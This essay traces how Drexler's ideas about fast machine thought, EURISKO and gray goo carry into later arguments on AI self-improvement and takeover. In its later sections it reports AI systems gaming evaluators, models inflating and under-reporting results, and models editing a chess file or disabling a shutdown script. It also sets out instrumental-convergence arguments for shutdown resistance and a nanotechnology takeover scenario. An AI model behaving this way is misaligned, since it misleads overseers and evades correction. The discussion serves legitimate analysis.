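EURISKO became famous among people who worried about self-improving AI. In LessWrong's reference entry, Alex_Altair, Swimmer963, cubefox and others call it one of the first recursively self-improving systems and say it has "legendary status". Much of that fame is due to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was interested in the program from his teens.

Yudkowsky (1996) told a mailing list that practically any popular account of AI covered EURISKO, but that he could not find details of how the program worked internally. In *EURISKO article obtained*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced that he had a copy of Lenat's paper "The Nature of Heuristics", which he had been looking for since he was about fourteen. Until then he had relied on "secondhand accounts", which he doesn't name.

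Drexler's chapter could have been one of these. On the same list, Fehlinger (2001) wrote that Yudkowsky had "apparently" learned of EURISKO from *Engines of Creation*. Broderick (2001) objected that Lenat's early work also appears in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter's popular book on minds and formal systems, and Fehlinger partly withdrew the remark. Hofstadter's book predates the tournaments, but Johnson and others had also written about them. Yudkowsky may therefore have first read about EURISKO in Drexler's book, but only his use of Lenat is documented.

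According to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, Yudkowsky considered EURISKO possibly "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". In his exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he asked why a program that could modify its own heuristics had not improved explosively. He answered that its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. Drexler had used EURISKO to show that machines could contribute to design, and had not treated its stalling as a puzzle.

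In a table of game-playing programs in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rates EURISKO as superhuman in collaboration with a human. His source, cited in the notes, is again Lenat.

The parasite story has a less certain history. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, tells it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) to argue that advanced systems will try to protect their measure of success from counterfeits. He calls the heuristic a "parasite", as Drexler had, while Lenat's 1983 paper calls it a "bug". The shared word slightly suggests that Omohundro had read Drexler, but the metaphor is obvious and he cites Lenat, so the present evidence does not establish more than a parallel.

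### Programs that generate and test designs today

The closest modern counterpart to EURISKO is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. As Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, a user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is separate code that scores each candidate. Language models read some of the best earlier candidates and propose changes, the evaluator runs the new versions, and a database keeps the promising ones for later rounds. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method, the best it was compared with. It also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips and improved job scheduling in the company's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

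AlphaEvolve avoids a problem that limited EURISKO. Lenat had to break code into tiny pieces because his program's edits were almost blind. AlphaEvolve uses a language model, which has learned from so much human code that it can make sensible changes to a long program. Later systems have made the search more efficient. ShinkaEvolve, released in 2025 by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, matched or beat the best known solution to a circle-packing problem with about 150 trial programs, while earlier systems had needed thousands.

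AlphaEvolve's evaluator, much like Lenat's protected code, lies outside the code that the system changes, so a candidate program can't simply set its own score. It can still exploit a badly written evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tested the system on 67 mathematical problems, and it sometimes got high scores by exploiting numerical imprecision in the scoring code. They had to write stricter evaluators to get real solutions.

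The division of labour is close to the one Drexler described, in which the engineer sets goals and the machine returns candidates. But someone has to express the goal as a test that a computer can run, which is harder for some goals than for others. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher named Yang as saying that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification".

Protein design is the most direct test of Drexler's forecast, because his 1981 paper proposed designed proteins as the first step towards assemblers. Software can now design proteins that don't exist in nature, and the biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design.

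This is automated engineering at the molecular scale, but many of the designed proteins only attach to a chosen target. The machines in Drexler's paper would also have to hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position and join them. In addition, the protein designs are evaluated in a laboratory, where making and testing a batch takes far longer than one of EURISKO's simulated battles, which lasted between two and thirty minutes.

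## Thinking a million times faster and the leap that follows

Drexler expected machines to outpace human engineers mainly because they would think faster. In chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, he estimated that an electronic device organised like a brain could run about a million times faster than a brain. He thought machines this fast, with assemblers to build their designs, would soon take many fields of technology to the limits set by natural law.

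### Where the factor of a million comes from

Drexler compares the parts of a brain with those of a circuit. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, responds in about a thousandth of a second. Experimental electronic switches in 1986 responded a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, while electronic signals travel about a million times faster, at roughly a third of the speed of light. Drexler uses the smaller ratio, a million, because signal speed would limit how fast the circuit could run.

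Drexler calls the comparison "crude" because a synapse is more than a switch. Synapses change their response with experience, and some form or disappear, which is how people learn. To reproduce this, he imagines a mechanical nanocomputer and some molecular machinery beside each switch. The nanocomputer would track the signals passing through and use the machinery to change the switch, much as a synapse's chemistry alters the synapse.

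In an endnote, Drexler estimates how much room all this would need. He assumes a quadrillion synapses, each with its own nanocomputer of 0.0003 cubic microns, for a total of 0.3 cubic centimetres. He allows the same volume again for memory. Wires could be about ten times shorter than the brain's fibres and a hundred times thinner, with a ten-thousandth of the cross-section, so the brain's thousand cubic centimetres of wiring would shrink to about 0.01. The total is a little over 0.6 cubic centimetres, and he concludes that one cubic centimetre would be enough.

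The sums are correct, and a quadrillion is at the high end of current estimates for the number of synapses. But such a small computer might not be able to capture everything about a synapse that matters to thought. If it could, a device one centimetre across would have signal paths about a tenth as long as a brain's, which raises Drexler's estimate to more than ten million times human speed.

Today's AI systems show that fast switches don't guarantee equally fast thought, though they don't test this estimate directly because nobody made them by copying a brain. A large language model has to process billions of stored numbers to produce each word. It typically writes tens or hundreds of words a second, which is much faster than a person but far short of a million times faster.

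### The sapphire block

Drexler uses the lower figure, a million, for his worked example. He describes a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, built by assemblers and full of cooling channels lined with circuits. A water pipe as wide as the block feeds the top, and another drains the bottom. Power cables and bundles of optical fibre come out of the sides. He admits in an endnote that assemblers could build a better cooling system, but the familiar plumbing makes the example easy to picture and his figures easy to check.

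| Quantity | Drexler's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 megawatts | A brain uses roughly 15 to 20 watts, and a million times 15 watts is 15 megawatts |
| Cooling water | Three tons a minute, leaving boiling hot | With American tons, the water warms by about 79°C, for example from 20°C to 99°C |
| Energy used in ten seconds | Almost two kilowatt-days | 150 megajoules, or 1.7 kilowatt-days |
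| Price of that energy | About a dollar | Nearer two dollars, at about five cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Work done in ten seconds | An engineer's year of eight-hour days | Ten million seconds of thought, or 347 eight-hour days |
| Work done in an hour | Centuries | About 360 such years |

Only the price is noticeably off, and the error doesn't matter because the same work would have cost tens of thousands of dollars in salary. Drexler also assumes an engineer who takes almost no weekends off. The block would complete an ordinary working year of 2,000 hours in about seven seconds.

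Cooling is the hard part, because if the block has a volume of a third of a litre, it gives off several hundred times as much heat per unit of volume as the core of a typical nuclear power reactor. Drexler recognises that cooling might limit such machines to lower speeds, but he argues in an endnote that his assumption about heat is pessimistic. A nerve cell uses more than a billion electron volts each time it fires. He calculates that a tiny mechanical relay could switch using less than a hundred electron volts, so a device that ran a million times faster might not need a million times the power.

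Chip makers have since run into the same problem. Clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s, largely because faster chips would overheat, so manufacturers have added more processors instead. Drexler also considers this kind of growth, citing a point by John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, that if one machine can hold the equivalent of a human mind, a building can hold ten thousand of them working together. Drexler adds that a large power plant could run each at ten thousand times human speed. If each mind needs 15 watts to run at human speed, this comes to 1.5 gigawatts, about right for a large plant.

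### Why a leap would end in a plateau

Drexler doesn't set out his argument as a list, but it has roughly this form:

1. The speed of human thought limits how fast engineering advances.
2. Machines could do the same thinking about a million times faster.
3. Good simulations, and small experiments that assemblers could set up in minutes, would mean that the machines seldom had to wait.
4. Many fields of technology would therefore advance very quickly until they reached the limits set by natural law.

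Drexler presents the leap as the next in a series of accelerations. Life improved slowly while it depended on genes, faster once people had language, and faster again once they had science. Machines that did the engineering would continue the pattern, but progress in each field would eventually stop at "a lofty plateau of achievement". Chemical bonds limit the strength of materials, for example, and thermodynamics limits the efficiency of heat engines.

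Even if a limit exists, a fast thinker may not find a design that reaches it. Suppose that each part added to a machine doubles the number of possible designs. A computer that tries them all and runs a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts, because doubling 20 times multiplies the number of designs by about a million. Engineers use knowledge to rule out most designs, and an automated system would do so too. The plateau is therefore most believable where the ideal design is simple, such as a flawless fibre, and least believable where it is complex, such as a drug that has to work in a whole body. Drexler claims a plateau only for "many areas", so his claim allows for slower fields.

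This argument depends mostly on speed. The leap Drexler describes doesn't require a machine to become cleverer than a good human engineer. He mentions in chapter 11 that AI systems could build better AI systems and produce "an explosion of capability", but he gives the idea only a sentence.

### Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson on fast progress

Drexler gives one sentence to the idea at the centre of I. J. Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

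Good's cycle of self-improvement may slow down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, as it did with EURISKO. Drexler's machines could do centuries of work in an hour without improving themselves, but they need extraordinary hardware. Good's cycle could run on ordinary computers if the software improved enough. Drexler's sentence in chapter 11 could have come from Good, but there is no evidence that it did, so it counts only as a parallel.

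In an early essay, *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), Yudkowsky combined speed with self-improvement. He supposed that computers double in speed every two years and that AI systems running on them take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so on paper the speed becomes infinite after four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a similar calculation in 1985, a year before Drexler's book. Both calculations assume that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. Drexler's argument doesn't depend on this assumption, because his machines gain their speed from a single change of hardware.

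Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* (2014) is closer to Drexler's. He defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". He argues that such a system is possible by comparing nerve cells with electronic switches and nerve signals with electronic or optical ones, as Drexler did. He calculates that a copy of a human mind running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

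For this factor, Bostrom cites a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky in an endnote and adds "see also" Drexler's *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky calculates that a mind a million times faster than ours would live through a year in 31 seconds. This agrees with Drexler's ten seconds, since his engineer works for only a third of each day. The endnote links Bostrom to Drexler's technical book of 1992, but it doesn't show that Bostrom took the idea from *Engines of Creation*.

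In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how concentrated rapid progress would be. Yudkowsky thought a single project could race ahead once its AI was able to improve its own thinking. Hanson thought useful improvements would come from many places and projects would trade or copy them, so no project would leave the rest of the world far behind. He still expected very rapid growth. By his estimate, the world economy had gone from doubling about once in a thousand years under farming to doubling every 15 years or so under industry, and another such change could shorten the doubling time to weeks.

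Drexler agrees with Yudkowsky that progress could be sudden, but the leap he describes requires assemblers, computers and design software to arrive together, which fits Hanson's emphasis on many contributions. One of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, "Total Nano Domination", considers what a group with advanced nanotechnology could do. Hanson and Yudkowsky were therefore both familiar with the topic, but this doesn't show that either man's argument about AI came from *Engines of Creation*.

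### How much experiments would slow a fast thinker

Drexler concedes that automated engineers would have to perform experiments, but he thinks this would delay them less than people might expect. Engineers in 1986 tested so much because ordinary materials are unpredictable. When someone forges a new alloy and bends it ten million times, tiny cracks form in ways that depend on details of the processing. Assemblers would build objects to exact specifications, so designers could calculate much of what they now have to measure. For the remaining experiments, assemblers would build small apparatus in minutes, with parts that could move more than a million times a second, and a million experiments could run at once.

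Drexler's sapphire block could do 60 years of engineering work while it waited ten minutes for equipment. Running a million experiments at once helps only if none depends on the result of another.

A standard computing formula, proposed by Gene Amdahl in 1967, shows how much this matters. Suppose that thinking takes up 90% of a project and experiments the other 10%. If the thinking becomes *a* times faster and the experiments *b* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ (0.9/*a* + 0.1/*b*) times faster. If thinking becomes a million times faster and the experiments don't speed up, the project is only about ten times faster. If the experiments also become a hundred times faster, the project is about a thousand times faster. The speed of Drexler's leap therefore depends at least as much on assemblers as on fast thought.

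Drexler's argument is strongest for mathematics, because a computer can do the checking as well as the thinking, and faster computers would speed up both. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal programming language, without anyone having to build apparatus or test materials.

In laboratory science, by contrast, a chemist who thinks of hypotheses ten times as fast but tests them at the old rate mostly ends up with a longer list of untested ones. The bottleneck moves from thinking to testing, as one would expect from Amdahl's formula.

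Drexler could fairly reply that this chemist doesn't have assemblers, since his claim about experiments was about a world that had them. But if AI arrives before assemblers, laboratories will still be as slow as they are now. Assemblers would not remove every delay either. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however quickly someone builds the equipment, unless a simulation of the human body becomes good enough to replace the trial.

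Bostrom deals with the problem much as Drexler does. He suggests that a very fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects, or to use nanoscale manipulators, since small limbs can move faster than large ones. His answer has the same weakness as Drexler's, because fast manipulators speed up the handling of molecules but can't make a patient age faster.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

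AI research avoids much of this delay because its subject is software. A researcher can test a new training method by running it on a computer, without waiting for metal to crack or cells to grow. AI research is also where Good's feedback would have to begin.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, looked for this effect at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AI could not yet make highly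 significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

The estimate is uncertain, and METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

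Outsiders can't examine the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. On the question most relevant to Drexler, METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

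A doubling may sound small beside Drexler's million, but it is a measure of progress, and Drexler's million is a measure of thinking speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speed of thought that would account for METR's figure. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The calculation has three steps:

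- A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve by more than a factor of two to double the overall rate. Had each supplied half the earlier growth, for example, software would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
- Software progress itself depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a formula where progress = √(labour × computing power), then labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. That gives a range of about four to nine.
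- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the pace. Cotra's final guess is about ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees have informally reported.

Cotra compares the result to putting each researcher in a "time warp bubble", where ten days pass for every day outside. This is Drexler's kind of acceleration on a much smaller scale. Cotra distinguishes it from hiring ten times as many people, since a team of ten seldom does ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person. McCarthy's building full of minds would have the same problem, which Drexler doesn't discuss.

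Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A company whose researchers became more productive, he argues, would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. On this formula, tripling the rate of progress through labour alone would require about seven times as much labour. If computing power grew in step with labour, each would only have to triple. METR did rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power used for experiments.

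These formulas also give a rough idea of how much a millionfold increase in thinking speed would speed up AI research. On Cotra's square-root formula, progress would become a thousand times faster if computing power for experiments stayed the same. But if every new idea required a fixed amount of computing power to test, extra thought would soon stop helping. Drexler's scenario is more favourable, because assemblers would also supply vastly more computing power. It remains uncertain which formula is right. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, warn that the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments to gather better evidence.

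*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks, and adds that researchers may not recognise others until they begin to slow progress. METR's failure to find a bottleneck in October 2026 is therefore good evidence about the near future, but weak evidence about an acceleration of a thousand or a million times.

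Epoch AI tested whether models could do AI research without human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had to invent a better way of training a language model. Each received 3,000 hours on the specialised chips that run AI systems and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

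Fable 5 failed to improve performance. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique also made training much slower. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% to account for the slowdown, and even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods.

The result is compatible with METR's, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them, and Drexler expected a period of partnership before full automation. The models Epoch AI tested were also older than some that Anthropic's employees were using, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. But newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still failed to match its score. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that both having an idea and carrying it out remain bottlenecks.

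Both of the original models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's report barely mentioned the repeats, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye therefore had to check every result themselves. As long as people have to check the results, research can't run much faster than they can check it, however quickly the machines think.

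## Runaway replicators and machines that displace people

In chapter 4 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler works out how quickly a machine that builds copies of itself could multiply. In chapter 11, he argues that such machines could crowd out living things and that AI systems could displace people.

### How fast a replicator could multiply

Drexler supposes that a replicator consists of about a billion atoms and can place a million atoms a second. It therefore takes a thousand seconds, or almost 17 minutes, to copy itself, which is about as long as a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide. Because the copies also make copies, the number of replicators doubles every thousand seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one replicator has become about 68.7 billion (2³⁶), whereas there would be only 36 new replicators if the original alone made copies.

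He then estimates the total weight of the replicators as they multiply. The table shows a check of his figures that assumes the atoms are mostly carbon, so that one replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms.

| Milestone | Drexler's figure | Doublings needed | Recalculated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 billion replicators | Ten hours | 36 | 10 hours |
| One ton | Less than a day | 65 | 18 hours |
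| The mass of the Earth | Less than two days | 138 | 38 hours |
| The mass of the Sun and planets | Four hours after the Earth | 156 | 43 hours, or five hours after the Earth |

Only the last figure is wrong. The solar system has about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth, so the swarm would need a little over 18 doublings, or about five hours, to grow from one to the other. After four hours, it would have only about a fifteenth of the solar system's mass. This error doesn't affect the argument. Neither does the assumed weight of a replicator, because making each one a hundred times heavier or lighter would move every milestone by less than two hours.

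The calculation leaves out limits on materials, energy and heat. Drexler acknowledges the limit on materials, noting that the bottle of chemicals feeding the replicators would run dry long before the end. A bottle with a kilogram of usable material would last about 15 hours.

Replicators would also run short of energy. Robert Freitas, a researcher in nanomedicine, estimated in a 2000 paper that they would need about 100 million joules to convert a kilogram of living matter. At that rate, the last doubling before the swarm outweighed the Earth would need nearly 800 times the Sun's output. The energy would end up as heat, and Freitas calculated that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they were to warm the planet by no more than about 4°C. Faster replicators would run hotter, so people could detect them sooner.

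These limits rule out a swarm that outweighs the Earth, but not a catastrophe. All the living things on Earth weigh less than a billionth as much as the planet, so replicators could destroy them very early in the growth that Drexler's table describes.

### Gray goo and the passage on AI

Writers had worried about runaway machines long before 1986. Freitas and Merkle trace the fear to the 1910s in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories keep consuming the planet's raw materials because nobody can tell them the war is over. In a 1972 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson warned that self-reproducing machines, if people used them unwisely, would offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

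In chapter 11, Drexler describes the danger at the molecular scale. Artificial "plants" that nothing can eat could crowd out real ones, even with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986. Artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He calls this the gray goo problem. He notes that the replicators need not be gray or gooey, but he uses the name to suggest that something able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass.

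Drexler turns to AI directly afterwards, and the two passages have the same structure. In the first, he argues that genetic evolution has limited life to what DNA and ribosomes can build, while assemblers could build all of that and more. In the second, he argues that evolution has limited thought to what brains can do, while machines could think faster and, working together, out-think whole societies. He introduces the points about AI with "again", and in both passages he concludes that the new system poses an obvious threat "from an evolutionary point of view".

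In each passage, Drexler also distinguishes competitive success from value. He writes that replicators might be "superior" in an evolutionary sense, but "this need not make them valuable". AI systems that displaced people need not be better "by any standard but brute competitive ability". This distinction follows from his account of selection in chapter 2, and it counters the view that machines outcompeting people must count as progress.

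The comparison is less helpful for judging whether the winners would have any value. Gray goo is an easy case, since it doesn't think or feel and hardly anyone would want a world full of it. A thinking machine, though, might have experiences or projects worth caring about. Moravec came to regard such machines as humanity's descendants and was content for them to take over. Drexler's argument shows that Moravec can't infer the machines' value from their success, but it doesn't show that they would be worthless.

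### Where the comparison breaks down

A replicator can displace living things just by copying itself with materials and sunlight that they also need, even if it has no goals. But an AI system can think far faster than people without competing with them for anything, for example if it is an engineering program that answers questions and then stops.

Drexler briefly allows for this difference when he writes that advanced AI systems might gain enough knowledge and power to displace people, "depending on their natures and their goals". Just before this, he observes that knowledge can bring power and power can bring knowledge. This explains how an AI that sought power could keep gaining it, but Drexler doesn't explain why an AI would seek power.

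Drexler's theory of selection could fill part of the gap. EURISKO's parasitic heuristic, H59, rose to the top without having a goal, because the program kept whatever scored well. AI systems that harm people could similarly spread if companies kept copying the ones that made money, whether or not the systems had goals. But Drexler doesn't make this argument in the passage on displacement, and it depends on people continuing to choose systems that harm them.

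### Drexler's retreat from self-replicating machines

Gray goo wouldn't need goals once it existed, but someone would have to build it first, and Drexler later decided that this was very unlikely to happen by accident. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in 2004, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient with machines that don't replicate themselves. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from more serious issues, such as strategic competition.

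The replacement was a nanofactory, which Drexler described in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015) as a machine, desktop-sized or larger, in which rows of tiny devices guide molecules into place according to a data file. These devices could not survive on their own, but a nanofactory could make the parts for another, so the number of factories could still double repeatedly. That is why the 2004 paper has "exponential" in its title.

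Freitas and Merkle quote a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of the five abilities that gray goo would have to combine in one tiny package:

- moving through the environment
- keeping out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light with a shell
- carrying a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them
- breaking down whatever it finds into simple raw materials
- building new machines from those materials.

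A bacterium does all of these things, but a device in a nanofactory only needs to build. Engineers would have to add the other four abilities deliberately, and they would have little commercial reason to do so. The Center concludes that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of producing gray goo by accident. "Absolutely" is too strong for a technology that nobody has built, but the reasoning is sound for nanofactories.

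Drexler didn't withdraw the claim that gray goo is physically possible. He and Phoenix wrote that building anything like a dangerous replicator "can and should be prohibited". They were more concerned about weapons, because weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract money. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology rewrote the 1986 warning about accidents as a warning about "criminally irresponsible misuse". In the revised warning, the danger from replicators depends on someone's goals, as Drexler had already written of AI.

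### Why an AI with a harmless goal might seek power

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

Omohundro explains in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that an agent with inconsistent preferences can spend resources and gain nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove such inconsistencies and act as though it had a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. It would then choose the action with the highest expected score.

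A robot whose score depends on chess has reasons to pursue several other aims. It can't play while switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because its future actions would then no longer serve chess. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds copying, because a system with copies in many places loses little if one is destroyed. A goal-directed AI might therefore become a replicator, though copying would be only a means to its goal.

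Suppose the robot gives each future game one point and expects to play *N* more games if it keeps running. Resisting shutdown would succeed with probability *p* and use up effort worth *c* points. Resisting is then worth *pN* − *c* points and allowing the shutdown is worth zero, so the robot resists if *pN* is greater than *c*. Resistance is pointless for a feeble robot because its *p* is tiny, but a capable robot with an open-ended goal has a large *p* and a large *N*. Its designers could change the result by giving it points for shutting down when told to, but they would have to do so deliberately and get the amount right.

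In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) credits Omohundro with the underlying idea and develops it into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. This thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims would help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

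He prefers the word "reasons" to "drives", since an agent can have a good reason to do something without feeling an urge to do it. He points out that most people have a reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call this a human drive.

These aims could lead to conflict even if the final goal seems modest. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as no other action served its goal better. He also names molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating spacecraft as technologies that would serve an extremely wide range of goals. Drexler treated replicators and AI as separate dangers in chapter 11, but if Bostrom is right, a superintelligence would have a reason to build replicators.

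Omohundro and Bostrom make the threat much broader than Drexler did by arguing that giving an AI a harmless goal, such as playing chess, isn't enough to prevent it from displacing people. But Bostrom's claim about unlimited resources applies mainly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals and the technology to expand easily. He concedes that an agent without such technology may not find expansion worthwhile, and that rivals would complicate an agent's reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands.

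### Objections to the argument from goals

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Such an agent would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its existing desires and keep more options open later. But he finds no general bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as survival or acquiring resources. He therefore thinks that the biases at best weakly support the prediction that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

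Gallow's result depends on the assumption that an agent's desires are random. An agent with random desires is about as likely to favour an outcome in which it no longer exists as one in which it does. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, wants more of something that it can produce only while it is running. Developers train AI agents to finish tasks, so those agents' goals aren't random either, and an agent usually has to stay on and have access to a computer to finish a task. Gallow's argument is therefore stronger against a claim about all possible minds than against a prediction about the systems companies build.

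Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a different objection, which is that a chess program only searches among possible moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. No amount of computing power could lead it to steal money, because stealing money isn't a move in chess. This is correct for ordinary chess engines, which have beaten the best human players for decades and have never resisted being shut down.

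It doesn't apply to an AI agent that can run commands on a computer, because such an agent can do much more than make chess moves. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess engine, and some edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. The OpenAI model that broke into another company's systems to steal test answers did something similar on a larger scale.

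Palisade also found that several OpenAI models sometimes disabled a script that would have shut them down during a set of maths problems. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) had said that Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning behind such behaviour. But the cause may have been confusion about the instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared when they made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems.

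That also fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as something designers can counteract. These experiments show that current models will sometimes get around an obstacle to finish a task, but not that the models seek power in general or would keep seeking it after the task was over.

### Nanotechnology as a superintelligence's tool

Later writers also had to explain how an AI confined to a computer could act on the physical world, since wanting power wouldn't by itself let it displace people. Yudkowsky's usual example is molecular nanotechnology.

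In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an AI that can predict how proteins fold. It designs proteins that will fit together into a crude molecular machine, then emails their DNA sequences to laboratories that make such things to order. The laboratories post the products to someone whom the AI has paid or tricked into mixing them. The resulting machine takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and builds a better machine, which builds a better one still. Drexler's 1981 paper proposed much the same path from proteins to tougher materials.

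Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week, which is a short time for laboratory work but would be about 19,000 years of thought for a mind running a million times faster than a person's. He added that this was only the plan he could think of, and that the AI might find a better one.

The plan became more explicitly deadly in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a widely read list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The molecular machines now build "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. They spread worldwide on high-altitude winds, enter people's bloodstreams and strike simultaneously. They resemble the tough artificial bacteria in Drexler's chapter 11, except that an AI makes them on purpose. Drexler's 2004 revision dealt with accidents, so it does not address this scenario.

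In this scenario, nanotechnology would replace human workers as well as kill them. An AI that killed everyone with an ordinary plague would leave nobody to run the power stations that keep its computers on. Machines that could copy themselves and build almost anything would do that work instead.

Yudkowsky calls the scenario a "lower bound", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and probably more. If the plan would work, this is a reasonable argument, and critics can't refute it merely by saying that a superintelligence would choose a different method. But the plan sets a lower bound only if it is feasible, so critics can still challenge its chemistry.

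Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend the chemistry in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They begin with algae, which are tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Self-replicating machines are therefore possible, and the question is how far an engineer could improve on them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the answer to be very far, for two reasons:

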